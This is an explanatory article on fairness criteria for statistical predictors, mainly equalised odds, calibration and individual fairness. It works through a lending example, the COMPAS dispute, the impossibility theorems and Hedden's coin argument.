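# Equalised Odds and Individual Fairness: What a Fairness Intervention Should Be Measured Against

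## Predictions, errors and two kinds of intervention

Algorithmic fairness is the study of when it is fair to use statistical predictions about people in decisions that affect them. Banks predict who will repay a loan, courts predict who will return for trial, and schools predict who will drop out. They then use these predictions to decide whom to lend to, detain or tutor. Over 60% of the US population lives in a jurisdiction where judges use risk assessment tools, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

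When such a system seems to favour one group, people may change it to make it fairer, and they must then judge whether the change worked. One way is to compare error rates between groups. The best-known condition of this kind is equalised odds, which requires the predictor to make each kind of error at the same rate in every group. Another way is to compare individuals. Individual fairness requires that people who are alike for the task at hand get similar treatment. Both conditions depend on scores, counts and rates.

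### From a score to a decision

A predictor is a rule that uses a person's features, such as income and credit history, to guess an outcome, such as whether they will repay a loan. Many predictors first produce a score. In the simplest case the score is an estimated probability, so 0.8 means an estimated 80% chance of repayment. A threshold then turns the score into a decision, with the lender approving everyone above it and refusing everyone else.

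The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The textbook chapter *Classification* shows that a threshold of one half gives the fewest errors, so it is the right choice when both kinds are equally bad. The threshold should be higher if wrongly saying yes is worse. Suppose a lender loses three times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. Lending then breaks even at a 75% chance of repayment, because a three-in-four chance of earning one unit balances a one-in-four chance of losing three. Raising the threshold reduces defaults but also turns away more people who would have repaid.

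The prediction and the decision are still separate. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023) point out in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* that a bank that knows an applicant's chance of repayment must also consider the interest rate and its own business strategy. They conclude that "fair" and "unfair" properly describe the whole decision system, since a prediction affects people only through how somebody uses it. For simplicity, the lender in the example below approves exactly those applicants it predicts will repay.

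### Counting the errors

The lender scores 4,000 applicants from group A and 4,000 from group B. In group A, 2,400 would repay a loan and 1,600 would default. In group B, 1,200 would repay and 2,800 would default. Repayment is the positive outcome, so an approval is a positive prediction. Each applicant is therefore a true positive, false positive, true negative or false negative.

| | Group A | Group B |
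|---|---|---|
| True positives (approved, would repay) | 1,920 | 720 |
| False positives (approved, would default) | 320 | 120 |
| False negatives (refused, would repay) | 480 | 480 |
| True negatives (refused, would default) | 1,280 | 2,680 |
| All applicants | 4,000 | 4,000 |

The example stipulates whether each applicant would repay, but a real lender could not fill in the whole table because it sees repayment only on the loans it grants. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) discusses this problem as selective labels. The lender can only estimate whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and the estimate may be poor for kinds of people it has never lent to.

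We can calculate several rates from these counts. They differ mainly in their denominators, meaning the set of people each rate is a share of.

- The base rate is the share of all people in a group who would repay. It is 60% in group A (2,400 of 4,000) and 30% in group B (1,200 of 4,000).
- The true positive rate is the share of a group's repayers whom the lender approves. It is 80% in group A (1,920 of 2,400) and 60% in group B (720 of 1,200).
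- The false positive rate is the share of a group's defaulters whom the lender approves. It is 20% in group A (320 of 1,600) and 4.3% in group B (120 of 2,800).
- Precision, also known as positive predictive value, is the share of a group's approved applicants who would repay. It is 85.7% in both groups (1,920 of 2,240, and 720 of 840).

Each of the common group conditions requires one or more of these rates to be equal across groups. Demographic parity requires the lender to approve the same share of all applicants in each group. This lender fails it, approving 56% of applicants in group A and 21% in group B. Predictive parity requires equal precision, meaning that the same share of approved applicants repay in each group, and the lender satisfies it. The lender fails equalised odds because its true positive rates and false positive rates both differ between the groups.

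Unlike the other two, demographic parity ignores who would repay. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) object that it therefore rules out even a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. A lender with perfect foresight would approve 60% of group A and 30% of group B, violating demographic parity without making a mistake. They add that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each.

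The choice between the true positive rate and precision depends partly on whose viewpoint is taken. Mitchell and colleagues associate rates that start from the real outcome with the people being assessed. An applicant who would repay, for example, wants to know how often the lender approves such applicants. Rates that start from the prediction suit the decision-maker, who has only the prediction when deciding. Precision is also easier for the lender to measure. It can calculate precision from its own loans once they have been repaid or have defaulted, but for the true positive rate it also needs to know how many rejected applicants would have repaid.

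Overall accuracy, the share of all applicants whom the lender classifies correctly, is of little help here. It is 80% in group A and 85% in group B, even though the lender refuses a larger share of would-be repayers in group B than in group A. Accuracy is higher in group B because most of its applicants would default, and the lender correctly refuses nearly all of those who would.

### The false positive rate and its lookalike

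People often confuse the false positive rate with the false discovery rate, which is the share of positive predictions that are wrong. Both have the same numerator, the approved applicants who would default. The false positive rate divides it by everyone who would default, and the false discovery rate divides it by everyone approved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* uses the wrong denominator when it defines the false positive rate as the false positives "out of the total number of people predicted to have the trait".

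In the lending example, this mistake would change the conclusion. The false positive rates are 20% and 4.3%, while the false discovery rate is 14.3% in both groups (320 of 2,240 and 120 of 840). Anyone who followed the encyclopedia's wording would report equal false positive rates. They would actually have checked predictive parity a second time, because the false discovery rate is 100% minus precision.

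The word "positive" can also mislead, because it marks whichever outcome the analyst coded as 1. Studies of default often code default itself as positive, which swaps the names of the errors, as *Classification* warns. (The chapter's own case study of credit scores misdescribes the false positive rate as the rate of negative predictions among people who performed well.) With default coded as positive, the same lender's decisions would have a false positive rate of 20% in group A and 40% in group B, because a false positive would now be a repayer whom the lender refused. Readers should check what a new source counts as positive before comparing its false positive rate with anything.

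### Calibration

Precision applies to yes-or-no predictions. Its counterpart for scores is calibration within groups. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines this as requiring that, among the people in each group who receive a given score, the share who have the outcome equals that score. If 500 people in group B score 0.7, about 350 of them should repay, and the same proportion of people who score 0.7 in group A should repay. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a looser version, in which people with the same score must have the same chance of the outcome in both groups, but that chance need not equal the score.

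A calibrated score can still violate predictive parity, because the groups' scores may be distributed differently above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.75, and every approved applicant scores 0.9 in one group and 0.8 in the other. Both scores are calibrated, but precision is 90% in the first group and 80% in the second.

A score that is calibrated within both groups, with one threshold for everybody, could produce the lender's figures. Suppose the 3,080 approved applicants all score 0.857, the 1,760 refused in group A all score 0.273, and the 3,160 refused in group B all score 0.152. Up to rounding, each score matches the share of applicants with that score who would repay, and a threshold of 0.75 reproduces the table exactly. So the gap between true positive rates of 80% and 60% does not prove that the lender held group B to a stricter standard. In this example, the score puts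 a smaller share of group B's good borrowers above the threshold and leaves the rest among a large number of people who would default.

### Two meanings of "intervention"

Writers on fairness use "intervention" for two different things. One is a fairness correction, which is a change to a predictor, its data or its thresholds that is meant to make it fairer. Scantamburlo and colleagues sort these techniques by the stage at which they act. Pre-processing alters the data from which the predictor learns. In-processing builds a fairness requirement into the learning. Post-processing leaves the predictor unchanged but alters how its output is turned into decisions, for example by setting a separate threshold for each group, as the lender would do if it lowered the threshold for group B only.

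The other is the programme, the benefit or burden that someone assigns based on the prediction. Loans, pretrial detention, extra tutoring and places on training courses are all programmes in this sense.

Corrections and programmes need different kinds of evaluation. To evaluate a correction, an analyst compares the predictor before and after on a chosen measure, such as the gap in true positive rates, and counts any extra defaults or refusals that the change caused. A file of predictions and outcomes may be enough for this. To evaluate a programme, the analyst must find out whether the people who received it did better than they would have done without it, which requires a trial or other causal evidence.

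Education has examples of both results. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which an advising programme guided by student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. They also cite a study of Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which flags school pupils at risk of leaving early, where the effects on student success looked weak or null. The Wisconsin study was observational, so its conclusion is less firm than the trial's. Neither result shows whether the predictions were equally accurate for different groups of students. A school could equalise its error rates across groups and still send the pupils it flags to a course that doesn't help them.

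A good prediction may also change nothing because nobody acts on it. Liu and colleagues also describe a large pilot of a tool that recommended employment programmes for jobseekers. Randomly selected caseworkers had access to the tool's recommendations but largely ignored them.

Some programmes compete with other uses of the same money. Wisconsin launched its system in 2012 to address racial disparities in achievement and help more underserved students graduate. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) argues that judging whether the investment was worthwhile would require comparing the predictor with the state's existing ways of finding such students, and with spending on teacher training or better facilities. In its analysis, expanding screening capacity does more good than improving the predictions, except where the predictor explains none or almost all of the variation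 in outcomes.

The two questions also interfere with each other. The usual definitions of error assume that acting on a prediction doesn't change the outcome, and *Classification* gives dropout prediction as a case where this assumption fails. Suppose a school flags a pupil as likely to drop out, gives her a tutor, and sees her graduate. She is a false positive in the records, but she may just as well have graduated because of the tutoring. A school that tutored well would record many "errors" of this kind.

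The programme also determines whom an error hurts. Drawing on the legal and philosophical literature, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that more false positives for Black inmates seem unfair if a high-risk label leads to jail, but not if it leads to helpful services. Chouldechova mentions the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, a tool of the US federal courts that is meant to guide efforts to reduce risk, so its high-risk label can bring what may count as a benefit. Loans are harder to classify. A loan that the borrower cannot repay may damage the borrower's credit record, as Mitchell and colleagues note, so the 320 defaulters whom the lender approves in group A have not obviously benefited.

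### The lender's case

Among applicants who would repay, the lender turns away 40% in group B and 20% in group A. The lender can answer that its approvals are equally reliable in both groups, and that it may have applied the same threshold to everyone. A similar dispute took place over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. We can't tell from the table whether the lender's decisions are individually fair, because it doesn't include how similar any two applicants are.

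Identifying a remedy is no easier than deciding whether the lender is unfair. The lender could narrow the gap in true positive rates by approving more applicants in group B who would repay, or by refusing more such applicants in group A, which would not help anyone in group B get a loan. It could also look for information that identifies good borrowers in group B more reliably, or offer loans on terms that more people could repay, which would change the programme and perhaps the base rates.

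## Equalised odds: definition, measurement and enforcement

To satisfy equalised odds, the lender would have to close two gaps, one between true positive rates of 80% and 60% and the other between false positive rates of 20% and 4.3%. Hardt and colleagues named the condition in 2016, in a paper that also showed how to impose it on an existing predictor without retraining it. But *Classification* traces similar criteria to research on educational and employment testing in the 1960s and 1970s, including a 1978 review for the US Federal Aviation Administration that considered equal true and false positive rates.

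### The definition

Y is the true outcome (1 for repayment, 0 for default), Ŷ is the lender's prediction and G is the applicant's group. Equalised odds holds if Ŷ and G are independent given Y. This means that if you already know whether an applicant would repay or default, learning their group doesn't help you guess whether the lender approved the loan.

For yes-or-no predictions and outcomes, the definition comes down to two equations:

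P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

The first equation makes the true positive rates equal, and the second the false positive rates. A score also satisfies the condition if its distribution is the same in both groups among repayers, and the same in both groups among defaulters. Applying any single threshold to both groups then gives decisions that satisfy equalised odds.

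Equal opportunity requires only the first equation. Hardt and colleagues propose it for cases where one outcome is the "advantaged" one, such as repaying a loan or earning a promotion. People who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in each group, but the chance may differ between groups for people who would default. If default were coded as 1, the same equation would apply to defaulters instead of repayers.

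Equalised odds also limits how far approval rates can differ. A group's approval rate is its base rate times the true positive rate, plus the remaining share of the group times the false positive rate. McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, subtracts one group's approval rate from the other's. When both groups have the same error rates, the result is:

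approval gap = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × base-rate gap

For a predictor that does better than chance but makes some mistakes, the bracket lies between 0 and 1, so the approval gap is smaller than the base-rate gap but doesn't disappear. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) show in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that a predictor can satisfy both demographic parity and equalised odds only if the base rates match or the true positive rate equals the false positive rate. In one version of their mortgage example, a bank shortlists 30% of the applicants who would pay on time and 30% of those who would not, in both groups. This satisfies both conditions, but the bank selects no better than it would at random.

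### Reporting the gap

Few real predictors satisfy equalised odds exactly, so analysts report how far a predictor falls short. They measure two gaps between groups, one in true positive rates and one in false positive rates, and most tools combine these into a single number. Fairlearn, a software library for measuring fairness, reports the larger gap by default and offers the mean as an option. Research papers often use the mean, called the average odds difference. They also report the gap in true positive rates alone, called the equal opportunity difference.

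A correction can improve one of these summaries but not another. Suppose the lender reverses some of its refusals in group B, chosen at random. The table shows the gaps, in percentage points, if it reverses none, 26.3% or half of them.

| | None reversed | 26.3% reversed | Half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate gap | 20.0 | 9.5 | 0 |
| False positive rate gap | 15.7 | 9.5 | 32.1 |
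| Larger gap | 20.0 | 9.5 | 32.1 |
| Mean gap | 17.9 | 9.5 | 16.1 |
| Signed mean (B minus A) | −17.9 | 0 | +16.1 |

Reversing half the refusals raises group B's true positive rate to 80%, the same as group A's, but also raises its false positive rate to 52.1%. The correction fully satisfies equal opportunity and slightly reduces the mean gap, but it increases the maximum gap.

The last row shows that gaps in opposite directions can cancel in versions of the average odds difference that keep their signs. IBM's product documentation page *Average odds difference metric* interprets a score of zero as equal odds, and scores above and below zero as bias affecting different groups. In the middle column the signed mean is zero, yet the groups differ by 9.5 points on each rate.

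Using ratios instead of differences can change which gap between groups looks larger. Fairlearn also has a ratio version of its equalised odds metric, which by default reports the smaller of the two ratios. For the original lender, group B's true positive rate is 0.75 times group A's, and its false positive rate is 0.21 times group A's. The false positive gap is therefore larger when measured as a ratio, although the true positive gap is larger when measured as a difference.

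Similar disagreements occur with real data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, tested eight conventional corrections on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. With sex as the group, LTDD, a method that removes the parts of each feature associated with group membership, widened the true positive gap from 0.096 to 0.120 but narrowed the average odds difference from 0.086 to 0.082. Another method, CoT, had the smallest true positive gap (0.028, against 0.037 for equalised-odds post-processing), but post-processing had a smaller average odds difference (0.026, against 0.037 for CoT). The figures average four types of model over three random splits of the data, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

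*FairRF* (2026) found something similar when it weighed fairness against predictive performance. Equalised-odds post-processing of random forests came out best on average odds, but no method was clearly best on the equal opportunity difference. Still, the measures usually move together. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) found that changes in three common gap measures were positively correlated across 256 method-task pairings. An evaluator can avoid most of the difficulty by publishing both rates for each group, since readers can calculate any of the summaries from them.

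### What each group can reach

Hardt and colleagues remove the gap altogether by correcting the output of an already trained predictor. The corrected version, which they call a derived predictor, may use only the existing prediction, the person's group and a random draw. An analyst can design one from the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions in each group, without the applicants' incomes or credit histories. For this lender, those numbers are the eight counts in the table of its decisions.

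The method is easiest to see on a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. A perfect predictor is at the top left, (0%, 100%). The lender's rates are (20%, 80%) for group A and (4.3%, 60%) for group B. Equalised odds holds when both groups are at the same point, and equal opportunity holds when they are at the same height.

The lender can move each group's point without learning anything new about the applicants. Four simple policies mark the limits for group A:

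- Refusing everyone gives (0%, 0%).
- Approving everyone gives (100%, 100%).
- Following the existing prediction gives (20%, 80%).
- Doing the opposite of the existing prediction gives (80%, 20%).

The lender can also choose between policies at random. If it follows the prediction for a random half of the applicants and refuses the rest, the result is (10%, 40%), midway between those two policies. Mixtures of the four policies fill the four-sided shape between them, and no derived predictor can fall outside it. Group B's shape has corners at (0%, 0%), (4.3%, 60%), (100%, 100%) and (95.7%, 40%).

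If a point lies inside both shapes, the lender can reach it in both groups. The shapes always overlap, because the lender can refuse everyone or approve everyone, but those policies ignore the predictions. The analyst therefore looks for the point in the overlap with the lowest expected cost, given the cost of each kind of mistake. Hardt and colleagues show that this is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. Its four unknowns are the chances of approval for each combination of group and original prediction.

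### Correcting the lender's decisions

The best points are on the upper-left edge of the overlap. Group A's shape rises from (0%, 0%) to (20%, 80%), so along this edge the true positive rate is four times the false positive rate. The relevant edge of group B's shape runs from (4.3%, 60%) to (100%, 100%). It gains 40 points of true positives for 95.7 points of false positives, a slope of about 0.418. With f as the false positive rate, the edges cross where:

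4f = 0.6 + 0.418 × (f − 0.043)

This gives a false positive rate of 16.25% and a true positive rate of 65%.

This point is the most profitable way to satisfy equalised odds if a default loses between about 0.34 and 3.27 times what a repaid loan earns. If a default loses more than that, the most profitable way is to lend to nobody, and if it loses less, it is to lend to everyone. The lender in the earlier example, which loses three times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, falls just inside the range.

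To reach the common point, the lender keeps each approval in group A with probability 0.8125 and turns the rest into refusals, which multiplies the group's true and false positive rates by 0.8125. In group B it keeps every approval and reverses each refusal with probability 0.125. This closes an eighth of the gap between each rate and 100%, raising the true positive rate from 60% to 65% and the false positive rate from 4.3% to 16.25%.

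| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 1,920 | 1,560 | 720 | 780 |
| Approved, would default | 320 | 260 | 120 | 455 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 65% | 60% | 65% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 16.25% | 4.3% | 16.25% |
| Approval rate | 56% | 45.5% | 21% | 30.9% |
| Precision | 85.7% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 63.2% |

The "after" figures are averages, so any one run of the lottery would differ slightly. On average, the lender changes 815 of its 8,000 decisions. It withdraws 420 approvals in group A and grants 395 new ones in group B, 335 of them to people who would default. The gap in approval rates falls from 35 percentage points to 14.6, which matches McNamara's formula (0.4875 × 30).

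The lender now satisfies equalised odds but no longer satisfies predictive parity, because its approvals are much less reliable in group B than in group A. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) uses this kind of randomised post-processing as a benchmark, then removes the remaining conflict with predictive parity by adjusting the stakes of classification.

The correction also cuts the lender's profit from 1,320 to 195, counting each repaid loan as a profit of 1 and each default as a loss of 3. Enforcing equal opportunity alone would leave a profit of 1,080. The most profitable way to do this is to keep three-quarters of group A's approvals, which lowers that group's true positive rate to 60%, and to leave group B's decisions unchanged, so nobody in group B gains a loan.

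A lender might also have practical objections. The procedure can give different answers to two applicants with identical files, because chance decides some cases. The lender must also know each applicant's group and apply different rules to different groups, which *Classification* describes as a common objection to post-processing.

### Using a score

A lender with a detailed score can usually do better than this, because a score contains more information than a yes or no. Each threshold gives one pair of false and true positive rates, and plotting all the pairs gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Each group has its own curve, and the lender can reach any point between that curve and the diagonal by choosing randomly between thresholds. It can therefore give both groups the same pair of rates at any point under both curves.

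Where the two curves cross, one fixed threshold for each group may be enough. At other points, at least one group needs two thresholds. The lender refuses everyone in that group below the lower threshold, approves everyone above the upper one, and draws lots for those in between. Equal opportunity doesn't need the lottery when the curves are continuous, because the lender can find a threshold in each group that gives the desired true positive rate. The score described earlier for this lender wouldn't help, since it has only two values in each group and so contains no more information than the decision.

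Hardt and colleagues also prove that correcting a good score afterwards loses little compared with retraining it. If the score is each person's true chance of the outcome given the available features, the best derived predictor is the best of all predictors that satisfy equalised odds. If the score is only close to that true chance, the extra loss is at most 2√2 times the distance between the two, for a suitably bounded loss function. This distance is the largest difference between the two scores in the share of people above a threshold, taken over all thresholds and all combinations of group and outcome. The guarantee compares the corrected predictor only with others that satisfy equalised odds, so its loss may still be much larger than the original predictor's, as it is here.

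More recent methods relax the requirement of exact equality. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, also work with reachable regions but let the user set a permitted gap for each measure and impose several conditions at once. Precision makes this harder because it is a ratio of the other quantities, so they fix a target precision, solve the simpler problem, and repeat this for a range of targets. They then choose a mixture of thresholds that changes as few decisions as possible. On COMPAS and US census income data, they achieved approximate demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity together while changing few decisions. Allowing the lender gaps of up to 5 points in each rate would raise its best profit from 195 to about 650.

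### Credit scores from 2003

Hardt and colleagues illustrated their method with 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, which the US Federal Reserve had published in aggregate form. The scores ranged from 300 to 850. The protected attribute was race, categorised as Asian, Black, Hispanic or white non-Hispanic. People counted as defaulting if they went at least 90 days without paying a debt on any account over the following 18 to 24 months.

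Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for prime-rate loans, and 82% of people with that score did not default. The study therefore modelled a lender that breaks even at a non-default rate of 82%, so a default costs it about 4.6 times what a good loan earns. The study then calculated the lender's most profitable thresholds under several rules.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| No constraint (a separate profit-maximising threshold for each group) | 100% |
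| Race-blind (one threshold for everyone) | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

The race-blind rule cost almost nothing, but under it, among people who would not default, Black people were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people. Equal opportunity removed that difference at a cost of 7.2% of the maximum profit. Equalised odds cost more, 19.8%, because it also stopped the lender from using its more accurate predictions for white applicants. The paper describes an equalised-odds classifier as one that "must classify everyone as poorly as the hardest group". Equalised odds also made loans slightly harder to get for non-defaulters of every race.

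These percentages illustrate how the criteria differ and aren't estimates of a present-day lender's costs. Default on any account was chosen as the outcome because its higher rate made the differences easier to see. The chance of default on an individual new loan at the same score was only about 2%. *Classification*, which Hardt co-wrote, revisits the data and adds that the score can't be retrained with a criterion in mind using only aggregate figures, so the reported losses may be too high. The chapter counts only 174,047 people with both a score and a recorded outcome, of whom 133,165 were white and 7,906 were Asian.

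### Who pays for uncertainty

Hardt and colleagues defend equalised odds partly by its effect on incentives. A lender that only maximises profit may find that learning to predict well for a small group isn't worth the expense, and so refuse many good borrowers in that group. Under equalised odds, poor predictions for one group limit what the lender can do in every group, which reduces its profit. They describe this as transferring the "burden of uncertainty" from the protected group to the decision-maker, who, unlike the applicants, can reduce the uncertainty by collecting better data. Equal opportunity creates a similar but weaker incentive.

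The argument is plausible, but the incentive may not favour the group that needs it. Suppose new data enabled the lender in the running example to find 240 more good borrowers in group B without approving any more defaulters, raising the group's true positive rate to 80%. With no fairness correction, the lender's profit would rise by 240. Under equalised odds, its best common point would move to a false positive rate of 20% and a true positive rate of 80%, and its profit would rise by only 45. It would gain about 1,000 by halving the number of defaulters it approves in group A, because those errors limit the common point. The result depends on the cost of a default. If a default lost only as much as a repaid loan earns, finding the extra borrowers in group B would be worth 375 under equalised odds, more than without the correction.

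### Two explanations for the same numbers

Equalised odds depends only on predictions, outcomes and groups. Hardt and colleagues call measures of this kind oblivious because they do not depend on what the features mean or how the predictor uses them. To show what such measures miss, the researchers construct two imaginary populations. In both, the two groups are equally large, and about 88% of one group and 12% of the other have the good outcome.

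In the first population, the predictor can use a feature such as financial activity, which is related to group only through the outcome. A score based on this feature alone satisfies equalised odds. The predictor can also use a feature that only reveals the person's group, such as the language spoken at home. Adding this second feature makes the score more accurate because the groups have different base rates. The most accurate score therefore includes a bonus or penalty for each person's group, which looks like profiling.

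In the second population, repayment depends only on something like income, so people with the same income are equally likely to repay, whatever their group. One group tends to have higher incomes. The most accurate score is income itself, which doesn't seem directly discriminatory but still violates equalised odds. The correction subtracts points from one group and adds them to the other.

The two populations are constructed to have exactly the same joint distribution of group, outcome, most accurate score and corrected score. Any oblivious test must therefore give the same result for both, even though the correction removes a group-based adjustment in the first population and introduces one in the second. An analyst with a full record of the features still couldn't tell which population the data came from without also knowing what the features meant or making causal assumptions. Likewise,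 the lender's table of eight counts could come from a score that uses a stand-in for group membership or from one that uses income.

Hardt and colleagues do not consider satisfying equalised odds conclusive proof of fairness, or violating it proof of unfairness. They present it as a way to find possible problems for people who know the field to investigate. They recommend their correction only when better features and more data are no longer an option.

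The measure also depends on a trustworthy record of outcomes. Whether someone repaid a mortgage on time is fairly objective, but Bargh and colleagues warn that records of past human decisions, such as who was hired, may already contain discrimination. A predictor could satisfy equalised odds on such records by reproducing those decisions perfectly.

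## Do unequal error rates show unfairness?

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, the tool American courts use to predict reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. Its evidence was that the tool's error rates differed between Black and white defendants. Defenders answered that the scores were equally reliable for both groups. Computer scientists soon proved that no realistic tool could have both equal error rates and equally reliable scores, and philosophers have since argued about whether a gap in error rates is unfair in itself.

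### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS gives each defendant a risk score from 1 to 10, which judges in many parts of the US see when they decide on bail, sentencing or parole. It draws on up to 137 facts about a person, according to Fleisher in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*. Some come from criminal records and some from a questionnaire, but race is not among them.

ProPublica compared the COMPAS risk scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrest records. COMPAS was wrong about Black and white defendants at roughly the same overall rate, but it tended to make different mistakes about each group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes ProPublica's finding that the tool falsely flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. White defendants who reoffended were more likely than Black defendants who reoffended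 to have a low-risk label. The positive outcome here is reoffending, so a false positive can lead to someone losing their freedom. ProPublica found gaps in both the false positive rate and the false negative rate, which is 100% minus the true positive rate.

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguishes two of the other measures used in the replies. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, argued that the tool was equally accurate for both groups. In a blog version of the paper, Hedden explains that the company relied on the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Separately, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp found that about the same percentage of Black and white defendants reoffended at each score. This is the looser form of calibration that Chouldechova uses.

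All these findings can be true of the same scores. ProPublica measured how many of the people who did not reoffend had a high-risk label, while Flores and colleagues measured how many of the people with a given score reoffended.

### Why the measures conflict

The conflict follows from the definitions. Let p be a group's base rate. True positives then make up a share of the group equal to p times the true positive rate. For each true positive there are (1 − precision)/precision false positives. Multiplying these gives false positives as a share of the whole group, and dividing by 1 − p, the share who lack the outcome, gives the false positive rate:

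false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

For the lender in the running example, precision is 85.7% in both groups, so the middle term is one-sixth in both:

Group A: 0.6/0.4 × 1/6 × 80% = 20%

Group B: 0.3/0.7 × 1/6 × 60% = 4.3%

The first term is 3.5 times as large in group A as in group B. If the lender kept its precision and raised group B's true positive rate to 80%, group B's false positive rate would still be only 5.7%, against 20% in group A. If the lender instead cut group A's false positive rate to 4.3% at the same precision, it could approve only 17% of that group's good borrowers. The correction in the previous section equalised both error rates but lowered group B's precision to 63.2%.

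The same problem arises with COMPAS. In Broward County, rearrest was more common among Black defendants than white defendants. So if a tool's high-risk label is equally reliable for both groups and the tool flags the same share of reoffenders in each, its false positive rate must be higher for Black defendants.

As Hedden states Chouldechova's theorem, a yes-or-no predictor can have the same precision, false positive rate and false negative rate in each group only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. The identity above allows a slightly wider exception. A lender that approved half the good borrowers in each group and no defaulters would have 100% precision in both groups, so it would meet all three conditions whatever the base rates. This exception would disappear if the lender's refusals also had to be equally reliable in each group.

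Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem concerns three conditions on scores: calibration within groups, the same average score in each group for people who have the outcome, and the same average score in each group for people who lack it. All three can hold together only if the base rates are equal or every person's score is exactly right, at 1 or 0. The lender's calibrated score described earlier does not meet all three, as the theorem implies. Good borrowers average 0.74 in group A and 0.58 in group B, and defaulters average 0.39 in group A and 0.18 in group B.

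Replacing calibration with a weaker condition doesn't remove the conflict. Base rate tracking, which the philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed in 2022, requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. Every calibrated score satisfies it, because a calibrated score's average in each group equals that group's base rate. If the lender added 0.1 to everyone's score, the scores would no longer be calibrated but would still track base rates.

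Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, show that this condition also conflicts with equal error rates. They use the same average-score version of equalised odds as Kleinberg's theorem. Let f be the average score among people who lack the outcome, and m the average amount by which scores fall short of 1 among people who have it. For any group:

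average score − base rate = f − p × (f + m)

Base rate tracking makes the left side equal across groups, and equalised odds makes f and m equal. The base rates must then be equal too, unless f + m is zero, which happens only when every score is exactly right. Comparing ratios instead of differences gives the same result.

Some weaker combinations are possible. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose "spanning", which requires only that each group's base rate lie between the lowest and highest scores in that group. If everyone who will repay scores two-thirds and everyone who will default scores one-third, error rates are equal across groups and spanning holds for any base rate between one-third and two-thirds. Nielsen and Stewart do not claim that meeting this condition makes a predictor fair. A lender could also keep a calibrated score and apply equalised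 odds only to its decisions, as in the previous section's lottery, but its approvals would still be less reliable in one group than in the other.

These theorems do not show that fairness is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Green and Hu's objection that treating a clash of statistics as an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". Fairness may not require all the conditions that the theorems show to be in conflict.

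### Coins and rooms

Hedden argues that fairness doesn't require equal error rates. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If fairness requires a condition, every perfectly fair predictor satisfies it.
2. It is perfectly fair to predict coin tosses from labels that give each coin's true chance of landing heads.
3. A predictor that does this can have different error rates in two groups.
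4. Fairness therefore does not require equal error rates.

In the example, people receive coins at random, each labelled with its chance of landing heads, and then go at random to room A or room B. The predictor predicts heads if the labelled chance is above one half. To keep the arithmetic simple, the coins land heads exactly in proportion to their labels.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with 12.5% | 10 with a 60% chance of heads, 10 with 40% |
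| Predicted heads | 12, of which 9 land heads | 10, of which 6 land heads |
| Predicted tails | 8, of which 1 lands heads | 10, of which 4 land heads |
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |

Hedden lists eleven proposed statistical criteria of fairness, and this predictor violates all of them except calibration within groups. The impossibility theorems can't explain these violations, because the two rooms have the same base rate.

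The second premise is very plausible. The predictor ignores which room a person is in and uses the one fact that matters, and no other predictor could be expected to do as well. Hedden argues that even if people received prizes according to their predictions and tosses, the predictor would still not treat anyone worse because of their room. This is his reply to the objection that a prediction can't be unfair if nothing depends on it.

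Others object to comparing people with coins. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a paper written with Viganò, Heitz and Loi, which argues that morally different types of prediction call for different fairness conditions. As Fleisher explains their objection, the labels give each coin's own chance of heads, whereas a lender judges an applicant by how other people have behaved. Fleisher replies with a modified example, in which all coins from one factory run have the same bias and the labels come from past tosses of other coins from that run. The predictor now relies on how other coins landed, but it seems no less fair.

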